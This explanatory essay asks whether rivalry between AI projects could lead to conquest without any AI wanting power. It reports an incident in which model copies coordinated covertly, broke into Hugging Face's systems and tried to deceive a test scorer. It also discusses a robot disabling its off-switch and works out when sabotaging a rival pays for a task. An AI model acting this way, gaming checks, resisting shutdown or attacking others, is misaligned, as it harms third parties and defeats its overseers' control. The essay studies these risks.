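# Would competition between AI projects lead to conquest even if no AI wants power?

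## What is the argument, and how does it differ from the fear of an AI that wants power?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence, or a few people who command it, gains control over human affairs and the rest of humanity cannot win it back. The idea comes from philosophers and computer scientists who asked what would happen if machines came to do nearly all intellectual work better than people. AI companies and government institutes now fund efforts to prevent it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts whose answers gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people on nearly all tasks by 2047. Many people now expect this within a decade. Forty percent of the AI researchers in that survey thought power-seeking AI was at least 50% likely to emerge by 2043.

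Sceptics of AI takeover often say that a machine has no wish to dominate anyone. One reply accepts this but argues that if many companies, states and groups run powerful AI, competition between them might still lead somebody to use it for conquest, even if every system involved cares only about its task. If this is right, building AI with harmless aims would not be enough to prevent a takeover.

### Projects, copies and limited tasks

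The competition can be between projects or between copies. A project is a company, state or group that builds or runs advanced AI and decides what to use it for. A copy is one running instance of an AI program. Each copy has its own user and instructions, so two copies of the same program can work for people with conflicting interests. Conquest means using force, coercion or subversion to gain control over others that they cannot reverse. This excludes undercutting competitors' prices and occupying a province temporarily.

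A task-limited system is an AI whose aims, if it has any, end with the task somebody gave it. A phone's route planner, for example, shows the quickest road to the airport and then has nothing further to do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, draw a similar distinction between closed-ended goals, such as having fun tonight, and open-ended ones, such as maximising pleasure, which have no limit in time or space.

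A task-limited AI can be either a tool or an agent. A tool AI supplies answers or plans and leaves people to act on them, while an agent carries out many steps in the world with little human approval. The route planner is a tool, and a car that drives itself to the airport is an agent.

### The usual argument

The usual argument for expecting an AI takeover is that an advanced AI will have goals, and power and resources help with nearly any goal, so the AI will seek power and people may lose theirs.

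The middle sentence states what philosophers call instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals give reason to seek the same means, such as resources and power. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, describes this tendency as a preference for keeping options open, whatever the goal, and explicitly not as a robot's urge to dominate. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a system whose only goal is to prove mathematical theorems, which could use money to hire research assistants or pay for computers to search for proofs. "An AI that wants power" is therefore shorthand for an AI that pursues power as a means.

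Critics dispute the inference from "power would help" to "the AI will pursue it". Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates two claims that the philosopher Nick Bostrom joined in his well-known statement of the instrumental convergence thesis. The first is that certain means would raise the chance of reaching a wide range of goals, and the second is that a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue those means. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his own goals, but he still would not rob a bank because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. For a takeover, agents would also have to pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

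Joe Carlsmith, whose version Thorstad treats as a leading one, sets out the case for fearing power-seeking AI in six premises about the years up to 2070. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents. People will have strong incentives to build them. Aligned agents, which try to do what their makers intend, will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. Some misaligned agents will seek power over people. Their power-seeking will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

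### The argument from competition

The argument from competition keeps Carlsmith's premises that powerful AI is feasible and that people have strong reasons to build it. It has no premise about how hard alignment is, and the motive for seizing power can come from outside the AI.

1. Many projects, or many copies of one program, have powerful AI.
2. The AI can plan steps towards power, or carry them out, when its task or its owner calls for them.
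3. At least one project or system comes to use it in that way, by one of four routes:
   - a task goes better if a rival is out of action (the task route);
   - one owner among many has the ambition to rule (the owner route);
   - a project fears what its rivals will do (the fear route);
   - projects or systems that gather power outgrow those that do not (the selection route).
4. An attempt at conquest could succeed.
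5. So conquest is a serious risk even if no AI wants it.

Nobody appears to have published all five steps together. The list is reconstructed from the work of several authors, most of whom were addressing a different question and some of whom reject parts of it. This may be because the usual way of sorting AI risks splits the argument across categories. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) divides the subject into malicious use, the AI race, organisational accidents and rogue AIs. There, the owner route falls under malicious use, the fear and selection routes fall under the race, and the task route fits best under rogue AIs. Bales and colleagues set human misuse aside at the outset, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* covers people who use AI to gain power in a separate section.

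The conclusion follows only if steps 1, 2 and 4 all hold, along with at least one of the four routes in step 3. A critic who shows that a limited task never gives a system reason to take power has therefore ruled out one route but not the other three. An objection to step 2 or step 4 weakens the argument far more. Even if every step holds, the steps establish only that conquest could happen, and "serious" is a further judgement about how probable it is.

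The closest thing to the whole argument is an email exchange between Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011). Holden Karnofsky worked at GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and co-founder of Skype, was defending a small institute that studied the dangers of AI. Karnofsky imagined an AI that works like Google Maps. The user enters a goal, and the program only reports instructions for reaching it. His example of a goal was to become powerful, which is the plainest form of step 2. He thought such a program would be enormously dangerous because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted. He worried more that a person would use it to gain control of the world than that it would end up serving some senseless goal without limit.

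Tallinn then asked whether competing groups running such programs wouldn't be under enormous pressure to make their own program the most powerful, reduce the time it spent waiting for a human, and sabotage the others. Karnofsky agreed, especially about sabotage, but thought the point hardly relevant. He expected that switching on such a program one day before anyone else would be decisive, so the first reckless and unethical owner would probably win. He thought it very unlikely that there would be several programs, each with an owner of that kind. His doubt weakens the picture of many rivals threatening one another, but not the owner route, which requires only one such owner.

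### What each route requires

The task route requires the most of the AI. The system has to model the world well enough to recognize that a rival is keeping it from finishing the task, and it has to plan to remove that rival. Knowledge alone is not enough. In *The Resource Frame*, an essay he revised in January 2026, the engineer Eric Drexler points out that Bostrom's thesis applies only to systems that act on final goals, not to systems that merely reason about them. The argument from competition is also closest to the usual argument on this route, since a system that disables a rival for the sake of its task is a small-scale case of instrumental convergence. "No AI wants power" can then mean only that no AI values power beyond its use for the task.

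The owner route and the fear route require only human motives. The AI can be a tool that only answers its owner's questions, provided that the answers are good and somebody acts on them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung write that if several people have access to an AI that outdoes humans at all intellectual work, any one of them could try to subjugate the rest. Hendrycks and colleagues point out more generally that when many actors hold a dangerous technology, one is enough to cause devastation. The problem also applies to milder visions of AI. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler proposed that advanced AI could take the form of bounded services instead of independent agents, and he listed among the risks that such services could empower bad actors.

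Obedience makes it easier for an AI's owner to use it for conquest. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung observe that an aligned AI would help someone planning a dictatorship, while one that ignored its operators' wishes would be useless to them. They limit this reasoning to an AI that serves its owner, or some group of owners, at the expense of everyone else. If developers could align an AI with the interests of all beings that matter morally, there would be nobody outside the group to harm. Whether an AI is built that way would depend on what the project developing it chooses.

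Researchers disagree about how many owners would want to rule. Thorstad holds that very few people seek global power and that most find the prospect rather unappealing. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung find it plausible that many humans would take control of humanity if they could do so securely. Both remarks come in passing, in discussions of how an AI would behave. Even a few people who seek power might be enough for the owner route, but the relevant people are the small group who direct powerful projects, and they may be more ambitious than the average person or more closely watched.

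Fear could lead to conquest even without ambition. Suppose two states each run an AI project and neither wishes to rule the other. Each knows that the other might reach a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate all rivals if it chooses. Each therefore speeds up, which the other sees as a threat. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which steps that one side takes for its own safety make the other side less safe. The side that expects to fall behind then has a reason for a preventive strike, an attack now on a rival that it expects to be stronger later. Rendall and colleagues note that states have gone to war on such grounds, but also give reasons for doubt in this case, including that the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. A preventive strike also falls short of conquest unless the attacker concludes that it can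 stay safe only by keeping the rival down for good.

Selection is the process by which variants that grow or spread faster come to make up more of the whole, whether or not anyone intends it. This route to conquest therefore requires no plan or malicious actor, only differences between projects or systems and a contest that rewards gathering power. Rendall and colleagues argue that competitors that do not put power first will probably lose influence to those that do, which may threaten catastrophe even with aligned AI. Hendrycks and colleagues apply the same idea to the systems themselves and warn that natural selection among AIs may produce selfish traits. *The Resource Frame* contains the counterargument that developers keep the systems people find useful, which is more like breeding dogs and cattle than survival in the wild. Both arguments can be right, since customers may reward usefulness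 while rivalry between states rewards power.

The success claimed in step 4 depends on capability, not motive. Bales and colleagues name three ways in which AI systems might gain great power: abilities far beyond those of any human, sheer numbers (software is easy to copy), and people who hand over control because the systems are useful, as when an army lets AI direct its drones. They mean AIs that take power for themselves, but an AI's owner could benefit from the same advantages. Numbers help only if the copies work together, though, and copies that serve rival users may not.

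### Trying, succeeding, and what competition adds

People who discuss the argument often conflate three conclusions: that someone will try to use AI for conquest, that someone will succeed, and that competition makes either one more likely.

An attempt at conquest can be easy to make and have no chance of success. A month after the language model GPT-4 was released in 2023, an open-source project turned it into ChaosGPT, an agent with instructions to destroy humanity and establish global dominance. ChaosGPT collected research on nuclear weapons and posted tweets, but Hendrycks and colleagues report that it could not make workable long-term plans, break into computers, or survive and spread. This was an attempt of sorts, but it is almost no evidence that anybody will succeed. Success depends on how far ahead the attacker is and how everyone else responds.

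Competition could make conquest more or less likely than it would be if only one project had such AI. With more projects, there are more owners who might attempt conquest and more rivals to fear, but also more parties able to resist. Competition might therefore make attempts more frequent but less likely to succeed. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that wide access lets a single malicious actor do great harm, while keeping AI in the hands of a trusted few could entrench a totalitarian regime. If a day's head start is decisive, as Karnofsky supposed, rivals offer almost no protection once the first program is running. If leads are short and defences are strong, rivals may be the best protection there is.

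## Can a limited task give a system reason to take power?

In 2019, three of the best-known AI researchers, Yann LeCun, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, argued over this question on Facebook, where LeCun was then chief AI scientist. The debate began when LeCun posted *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (LeCun, 2019), an article he wrote with the neuroscientist Tony Zador. The article traces the impulse to dominate others to a survival instinct that animals have because they evolved, and argues that machines have neither the instinct nor the impulse because they did not evolve. Russell and Bengio replied, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces what they wrote.

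### The robot that fetches coffee

Russell answered with a robot that fetches coffee. He described it as a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between states, chooses an action in each and collects rewards. This agent gets a reward only for fetching the coffee. A person in the model might switch the agent off first, and the agent has a button that switches off the person. Suppose the chance of being switched off is 1%. The agent then has a 99% chance of fetching the coffee if it leaves the person alone and a 100% chance if it presses the button. Pressing the button is the best policy even though nothing in the model represents hatred or a love of power, and it would still be the best if the chance of being switched off were one in a million.

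LeCun said he understood this reasoning but that it would matter only if people clever enough to build such a machine were foolish enough to give it no safeguards. Once the coffee arrives, he wrote, the robot no longer has a reason to stay switched on, and people can turn it off. He argued that designers would not give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and that they would keep a way to add more. Even a very intelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack, much as people are to viruses. If all this failed, he argued, a second machine built only to stop the first would win, given similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones.

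Zador asked why switching off the human should be considered the best solution. He argued that unless the robot is omnipotent, attacking people is risky, because they will retaliate and may have built other robots to protect them. An omnipotent robot would have countless gentler ways to stay on, such as putting a force field around its switch. He compared killing the human to solving X + Y = 4 with X = 642 and Y = −638, which is correct but hardly the natural answer. Russell replied that switching off the human was optimal in the model as he had defined it. He added that a robot nobody can ever switch off is one of the outcomes he wants to prevent.

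Russell was right about the logic, and LeCun's first answer partly concedes it, since a robot that has no interest in surviving after it fetches the coffee still has an interest in surviving until then. They disagreed mainly about whether builders would fit adequate safeguards. LeCun thought that leaving them out would be like building cars without brakes. Russell pointed to Facebook itself, which had set its software to maximise clicks for years and then had to change the objective. LeCun found this unremarkable because the company had noticed the side effects and corrected them.

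Richard Mallah, who also took part, said that there are too many exceptions to write them all into an objective, and that people have strong economic reasons to sell AI before it is safe enough. The comparison with brakes is less reassuring when the possible victim is a competitor. Brakes protect the driver as well as other people on the road, but a safeguard that stops an AI from sabotaging its owner's rivals mostly protects the rivals, so the owner has less reason to pay for it.

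Bengio also worried that one person greedy for power might unleash dangerous AI on the world, which he found alarming even without superintelligence. LeCun replied that societies have long restrained people through upbringing and laws, and that they restrain corporations and governments too. He admitted that efforts to restrain corporations and governments sometimes fail, and he called this failure a more immediate existential threat than AI. He also wrote that a threat to humanity's existence has to be explicitly designed as one. Russell offered climate change as a counterexample, since nobody founded the oil companies to cause it. LeCun's claim is a reason to doubt that such a threat would arise by accident, but it gives no assurance that an owner won't design one on purpose.

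By 2026 Bengio and LeCun were arguing about whether AI should have goals. Bengio wants advanced AI to work more like a model that predicts and explains than an agent that pursues goals. LeCun disagreed in a post that the blog essay *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that no system can do anything useful without an objective, and that today's language models are unsafe because they have none and only imitate the people whose text they learned from. He recommends building AI that can do nothing except fulfil the goals people give it, within guardrails that are part of its design. Bengio told the World Economic Forum (2026) he was concerned that AI systems already have goals "that we did not put in". He compared training one to raising a tiger cub without knowing what the adult will be like.

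LeCun's machine is a task-limited system with guardrails. Whether it would attack a rival that stood in its way depends on whether those guardrails protect rivals. The kind of system Bengio prefers would have no task of its own to protect, so it would have no task-based reason to take power. Its owner could still use it to learn how to defeat someone, unless its makers had found a way to stop it from answering such questions.

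### What would make a takeover worth attempting

Joe Carlsmith, who set out the usual argument in six premises, has also listed the conditions under which an AI would have reason to attempt a takeover. Some of these conditions concern the AI's ability to act. It must be able to make plans, its plans must drive its behaviour, and it must stick to them long enough. People often fail to stick to plans, such as going to the gym every day. The AI must also consider a wide enough range of plans to include taking over the world.

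Two further conditions concern the AI's aims. It must care about bringing about some outcome in the world, even if only as a means to something else. It must also care about outcomes far enough in the future for a takeover to succeed and the power to be useful. If a robot has five minutes to fetch coffee and seizing power would take years, seizing power would not help it fetch the coffee.

Even an AI that meets all these conditions will try to take power only if it finds the attempt worthwhile. According to Carlsmith, that depends on how much the AI would gain from success, how well it could do without a takeover, how likely the attempt is to succeed, how bad failure would be, and how strongly the AI objects to the steps involved, such as lying or killing. He thinks the classic arguments leave out most of these factors because they assume an AI so capable that it could take over easily and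 in many ways. A slight benefit might be enough to motivate such an AI, but for a weaker one, how bad failure would be and its objections to particular steps matter a good deal.

Carlsmith considers the time horizon a weak point in the classic arguments. People will want AI that can, for instance, make money over the next year, which gives them a reason to build systems that care about the next year but no obvious reason to build ones that care about the whole future of the universe. But whether a time horizon is short depends on how fast the AI can work, and companies have commercial reasons to make tasks longer. Users may also dislike rigid deadlines, since somebody who asked for coffee in five minutes would usually accept a much better cup one second late.

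Deadlines protect humanity as a whole more than they protect rival projects. A system with a week to finish its task may have too little time to conquer a country but plenty of time to disable one competitor's computers. A short time horizon is therefore a good objection to the claim that limited tasks lead straight to conquest, but it does little to rule out sabotage.

### A task that is never certainly finished

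Bostrom argues that giving an AI a limited goal may not stop it from seeking power. Suppose somebody tells an AI to make at least one paperclip. After making one, it cannot be completely certain that it has succeeded, because its sensors might be faulty or the object might not quite count as a paperclip. More resources would let it check again and make spares, so if it has no other goals, it always has some use for more power.

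The argument depends on what the AI maximises. If it gives a value of 1 to having made a paperclip and 0 to everything else, then the value of a plan is the probability that the paperclip exists at the end. A plan that raises this probability from 99.9999% to 99.99999% is better, however much damage it does, because the AI gives the damage a value of 0. Giving the damage any negative value, however small, could reverse the result. As Carlsmith notes, the task needs few resources, so it can motivate a takeover only when taking over has almost no downside for the AI.

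A story from an online forum gives an extreme example, in which an AI is told to compute 1 + 1. The AI answers 2 and puts the chance that it is wrong at less than one in a quadrillion. Since nothing else matters to it, it keeps checking. It expects its owners to give it a new goal soon, which would end the checking, so it hides copies of itself to continue the work. Later versions of the program, with other goals, might find and delete the copies. The copies therefore set out to remove that threat permanently, and humanity is extinct within months. The story shows how a program's own successor can become its rival. It is not evidence about how real systems behave, since engineers do not have to build a calculator that acts on a negligible doubt.

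The proposed fix is to let the AI stop when the task is probably done. Its designers could set a threshold of, say, a 90% chance of success and accept any plan that reaches it. The calculator would then answer and stop, with no reason to take over the world just to become slightly more certain. But the threshold doesn't give the AI a reason to prefer harmless plans to harmful ones that also meet it. Designers would need to add one, for example by telling the AI to choose the acceptable plan that disturbs the world least.

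An AI told to stop once its task is probably done, say 90% likely, can still have reason to attack a rival. Suppose another system is working against it, so that no ordinary plan has more than a 50% chance of success, and disabling that system would raise the chance to 94%. Only the hostile plan then reaches 90%. The AI would need a further instruction to give up and report failure when no permitted plan is good enough.

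### What a rival changes

Take an AI with one day to buy a batch of computer chips for its owner, while a competitor's AI bids for the same batch. It could try to win the auction, or it could first knock out the other bidder. Three probabilities determine which is better for the task:

- p is the chance of getting the chips if it leaves the rival alone;
- q is the chance of getting them once the rival is disabled;
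- c is the chance that somebody stops the attempt, in which case it gets nothing.

Leaving the rival alone succeeds with probability p. Attacking succeeds with probability (1 − c)q, where c is the chance that someone stops the attempt and q is the chance that the AI gets the chips if nobody does. Attacking is better for the task when (1 − c)q is greater than p, which means c must be less than 1 − p/q. If q is 0.95, the limits on c are as follows.

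| Chance of success if the rival is left alone (p) | The attack pays if the chance of being stopped (c) is below |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 5% |
| 0.80 | 16% |
| 0.50 | 47% |
| 0.20 | 79% |

If the AI would probably win anyway, it has reason to attack a rival only if it is nearly certain to get away with it. If the rival halves its chance of winning, attacking makes sense even when the chance of being stopped is almost 50%. The AI therefore has more reason to attack strong rivals than weak ones, unless their strength also makes them harder to attack. Zador's point about retaliation applies here, because defences and protector robots make an attack more likely to be stopped.

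This calculation omits nearly everything that ordinarily keeps people and companies from sabotaging each other, but it can include a penalty. If the task is worth 1 and being stopped brings a penalty of L on top of the lost value of the task, the attack is worthwhile only when c is below (q − p)/(q + L). With p at 0.50 and a penalty equal to the value of the task, the limit on c falls from 47% to 23%. With a penalty ten times as large, it is 4%. A penalty deters the attack only if the AI takes it into account, or if its owner does and controls the AI.

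Rules and trained refusals work differently because they can apply even when nobody would find out. Suppose the AI counts a penalty for any act of sabotage, detected or not. Once that penalty exceeds q − p, sabotage isn't worthwhile even if it were certain to go undetected. A penalty just over 0.05 is enough in the first row of the table, but the third row requires one above 0.45. A refusal that held in ordinary tests might therefore fail when a rival makes the task much harder. An absolute prohibition would avoid this problem if training could instil one reliably.

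The deadline also matters, because if disabling the competitor would take two days, the AI cannot do it before the auction ends. And p should be the chance of success under the best permitted plan, which might be to raise the bid, propose splitting the batch or ask the owner what to do. Ignoring such plans makes sabotage look more attractive than it is.

Disabling a rival bidder for a day also falls far short of conquest. An AI that faced the same competitor in one auction after another might have reason to do something more lasting, since putting the rival out of business permanently could take less effort than repeating the attack each time. But competing in a series of auctions is a much longer task than buying one batch of chips.

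### Does rivalry give almost any AI reason to arm?

Turchin and Denkenberger make a much stronger claim about rivals in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*. They argue that an AI able to improve itself will acquire the means to kill its opponents or impose its will on them without negotiation, a process they call militarization. These opponents could include its owners, nation states, other AI teams and other AIs. Even its creators might start a second instance of the same program with different goals. They suggest that if a thousand teams each completed an AI at a random time within a year, the second AI would typically appear about eight hours after the first.

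Turchin and Denkenberger's basic argument applies to AI that aims at its own long-term existence, or whose goals have no limit and affect the whole Earth. Such goals will conflict with somebody else's, and the AI will need to win. This can happen even when the goals are kind, because an AI that wants to protect everyone has to be able to reach everyone, and two benevolent AIs might arm against each other if neither could prove its intentions. A task-limited system meets neither condition. Turchin and Denkenberger say that an AI with no aim of world domination would probably have little effect on global events.

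They then extend the argument to AI with any set of goals. In a contest with armed rivals, they write, such an AI must either lose and disappear or behave for a while as if winning were its only goal, much as civilians put on uniforms in wartime. A system with a limited task faces this dilemma only if losing would prevent it from finishing. The coffee robot has no reason to resist disappearing once the coffee is on the table. Before then it has a reason to resist, but only as far as necessary to deliver the coffee.

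Thorstad's June 2026 paper distinguishes between power being useful to an AI and the AI pursuing it. Turchin and Denkenberger's argument needs to get from the first to the second, but they do not show how. Thorstad examines two leading attempts to justify that step and finds that neither succeeds, though he does not discuss rivalry between AIs.

The first is that training will produce AI with the wrong goals. Thorstad agrees that it sometimes does. One agent, rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes, put a bucket over its head. Another learned to collect keys when it should have been opening chests. But he argues that these were simple systems, and that a slightly wrong goal, such as caring a little too much about green tea, does not lead to catastrophe. He asked GPT-4o, a language model he calls far from the best, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer as quickly as possible.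 It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

The second attempt is a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues proved about agents that move between states with different rewards. Suppose an agent can either enter a room with several states or shut down permanently. Across all the ways of shuffling the rewards among the states, entering the room is the better choice at least as often as shutting down, because the room offers more options. Turner and colleagues conjectured from such results that the best policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

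Thorstad replies that an agent can avoid shutdown without disempowering humanity, and that the theorem proves nothing about disempowerment. He also shows that if designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, where the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave, then most arrangements of rewards favour counting sheep. Anyone who objects that a clever agent would see through this has given up the idea that counting states predicts what agents do. Finally, we learn little about a trained agent by shuffling rewards. Thorstad would rather help an old woman across the street than rob her, and the fact that many conceivable sets of values favour robbery did not make him likely to end up with one.

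These objections defeat the claim that rivalry makes almost every AI arm itself. An armed rival makes weapons more useful, but it does not make an AI willing to use them, and an AI that prefers losing to fighting can accept defeat. Turchin and Denkenberger could answer that the remaining AIs would then be the ones that fought. That may be true, but it is an argument about which AIs survive, not about what a limited task gives a system reason to do.

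Thorstad's objections are weaker against the auction example, because it does not rely on counting possible goals. It involves one task and one obstacle, and the question is when removing the obstacle would help. The example still assumes that the AI would be willing to remove it. Thorstad's evidence on that point is a conversation in which a model explained what it would do. A month later, there was also evidence from how a large number of AI agents acted under pressure.

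### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an AI has to use a specified software weakness to retrieve a hidden string of text. The company launched tens of thousands of copies, each supposed to work alone, but many found a way to communicate, and some broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model and acknowledges that the models, which were running with reduced safeguards, acted against the goals of their assigned tasks.

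Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the incident at OpenAI's offices. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a safety group. They counted about 1,200 copies that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 copies joined the attack, including more than 90% of the 533 that were using the board before the attack began, who joined soon after it started.

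Wijk and colleagues concluded that the main motive was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that the copies could deceive it. The copies already had a way to produce the hidden text, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the copies could have passed without attacking anyone. Early accounts instead described the models as looking for answers. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had searched Hugging Face's datasets for material that would let them pass the test, and quoted OpenAI's explanation that they were acting "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem".

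Many copies were trying to deceive the scorer because their tasks were impossible. An estimated 30–40% of the benchmark's target programs cannot be exploited through the specified weakness, which was unintended. In the terms of the auction example, p was close to zero for these copies, and when p is zero, an attack improves the chance of success unless it is certain to be stopped. A copy could have reported that it had failed, but that would not have earned a passing score. The incident is therefore strong evidence about what some models do when honest effort cannot succeed, but weaker evidence about tasks that an AI can probably finish by permitted means.

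The attack also counts against relying on what a model says about right and wrong. Wijk and colleagues found that copies recognised it as unethical and outside their task, and joined anyway. A model can give the correct moral reasons, as GPT-4o did in a conversation with Thorstad, but the July transcripts show that some models do not act on them. OpenAI had not built the internal model to display dangerous behaviour, and about 5% of the copies were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model whose cyber safeguards OpenAI had turned off for the test. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* maintains that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the activity.

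The copies were not purely task-limited, however. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Some acted as recruiters, seeking out copies that had less to lose because little of their working budget was left. A system that cared only about its own score would have no reason to volunteer for such a risk. Wijk and colleagues found that the copies were generally inclined to help their peers. A researcher suggested that this might come from training in which OpenAI's models had learned to collaborate, but the team did not investigate that explanation.

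Some details may be wrong. The three investigators had six days on site and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident. The investigators checked what they could by hand but could not rule out that the model had misled them. They also agreed not to examine whether the copies would have done something worse in other circumstances.

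The copies attacked Hugging Face for information it might hold, but they were not competing with it or with any other project. They were not competing with one another either, since one copy's success did not lower another's score, and many had the same or similar tasks. This made cooperation easy. It might be harder for copies working for opposing companies, and experiments that set models against each other are a better guide to that case.

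The incident answers the objection that an AI with no wish for power will leave other people's property alone. In July, hundreds of copies broke into another company's systems to raise a test score. Nothing in the investigators' account suggests that they wanted lasting control over anyone, and they did not need it to get a higher score. A copy whose owner wanted a competitor permanently beaten would have had a reason to seek that control.

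## Is one project, or one copy, out of many enough?

Nobody ordered the copies in the July incident to attack Hugging Face, but an owner who wanted to rule would give such an order. The simplest reason to expect this is that if enough people control powerful AI, one of them will eventually tell it to seize power, even if nearly all the others only want help with their work.

### The arithmetic of many owners

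Suppose each of N projects has a probability p of attempting conquest over some period, and no project's choice depends on any other's. The chance that one project holds back is 1 − p, so the chance that they all do is (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one attempt is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^N

Most attempts might fail. If each of N projects tries with probability p, and each attempt succeeds with probability s, the chance that at least one project succeeds is 1 − (1 − ps)^N. The results below use p = 1%.

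| Number of projects (N) | At least one attempt | At least one success if s is 10% | At least one success if s is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 50 | 39% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% | 5% |

These inputs are illustrative, since nobody knows p or s. With 500 projects, an attempt is almost certain, but if only one attempt in a hundred works, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 5%.

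The table also treats s as fixed as N changes, although every additional project is another party that might resist. If s were 100% with five projects, 10% with fifty and 1% with 500, the risk of a success would be about 5% in all three cases.

The chance that a project tries, p, will also vary between projects. A single project with a 50% chance of trying adds more risk than fifty projects with a 1% chance each do together. Hendrycks and colleagues, who worry about people releasing harmful AI on purpose, put sociopaths and psychopaths at around 3% of the population. That figure can't be used as p, because most such people never try to rule a country and projects do not pick their leaders at random.

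The length of the period matters too. If p is 1% a year, fifty projects running for ten years have 500 opportunities, which would put the chance of at least one attempt at 99%. But this assumes that a project's choice each year is independent of its earlier choices, and a leader who has held back for nine years will probably hold back in the tenth unless something changes.

### Copies that fail together

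Projects are probably not independent of each other, because they watch and imitate each other. Copies of one model usually aren't independent either, because they have the same training and safeguards. If one copy refuses a request, most of the others will too, and wording that gets past one will probably get past the rest.

In the extreme case, all copies behave identically. If the model has a 1% chance of obeying an order to seize power, the risk of at least one attempt is 1% whether there is one copy or 500. On average, five of the 500 copies obey, the same as if they were independent. But independent copies would almost always produce several attempts, whereas identical copies have a 99% chance of producing none and a 1% chance of producing 500 at once. Correlation makes attempts rarer but larger, and a larger attempt is more likely to succeed if the copies work together.

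The July incident fits this pattern, since nearly all the copies already using the message board joined the attack. But they were also influencing one another there, so their shared training may not fully explain why they joined.

An attempt of this kind needs both an owner who gives the order and a copy that obeys, and owners differ much more than copies do. Suppose 1% of owners would give the order and the model's refusal fails 10% of the time. If refusal fails independently in each copy, 500 owners with one copy each produce a 39% chance that some copy obeys. If instead there is a 10% chance that every copy has the same flaw and a 90% chance that none has it, the chance that some copy obeys is just under 10%, and adding owners can't raise it above 10%. A shared safeguard therefore protects well against large numbers of users, but once somebody finds a way around it, it may not protect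 against any of them.

For refusals, the number of separately trained models thus matters more than the number of copies. Even separate models may be more alike than they appear. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies including Moonshot and DeepSeek of copying its Claude models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

### When the project that acts means well

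The leaders of a project might seize power because they sincerely believe that the world would be safer under their control than if they waited for somebody worse to seize it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why somebody may well act on such a belief even when it is false and everyone has good intentions.

In the unilateralist's curse model, each of N agents can take some step alone and wants to take it only if it would be good for everyone. No agent knows the step's true value. Each estimates it with a random error and acts if the estimate is above zero, so the most optimistic agent's estimate determines whether anyone takes the step. If the step is harmful, an agent will take it only after overestimating its value enough to think it is good, and the more agents there are, the more likely it is that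 at least one will do so.

If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a single agent acts mistakenly about 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one does so is about 50%, using the same formula as for attempts with p at 16%.

One of Bostrom and colleagues' historical examples involves fear of a rival. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium might produce an enormous explosion, and he decided to tell no one. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, and this started the British project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

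The curse arises only if each agent can act without the others' consent, the agents' errors are at least partly independent, and the agents don't allow for the possibility that they are the most optimistic. The model also assumes that the step is equally good or bad whoever takes it. Conquest does not fit this assumption, because the leaders of each project may think the world would be safe only in their own hands. They would then tend to overestimate the value of acting, which makes a mistaken attempt more likely than in a model whose agents have no such bias.

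Leaders can correct for the curse by treating other projects' restraint as evidence against taking the step. Bostrom and colleagues work out a case in which the step is as likely to be good as bad before anyone studies it. With two agents, each should act only if it estimates the step's value at more than 0.54, and with four the threshold rises to 1. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest simpler rules, such as holding a vote or deferring to existing laws.

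One objection is that people who acted alone have often been right. Bostrom and colleagues raise it themselves, with the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. They reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons. An online essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, takes up their concession. But even if acting alone often turns out well, conquest is a poor choice for a bold experiment, because people living under a conqueror would have no way to undo the mistake, not even the arguing and voting that were still open to Ellsberg's opponents after his leak.

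### If anyone could do it

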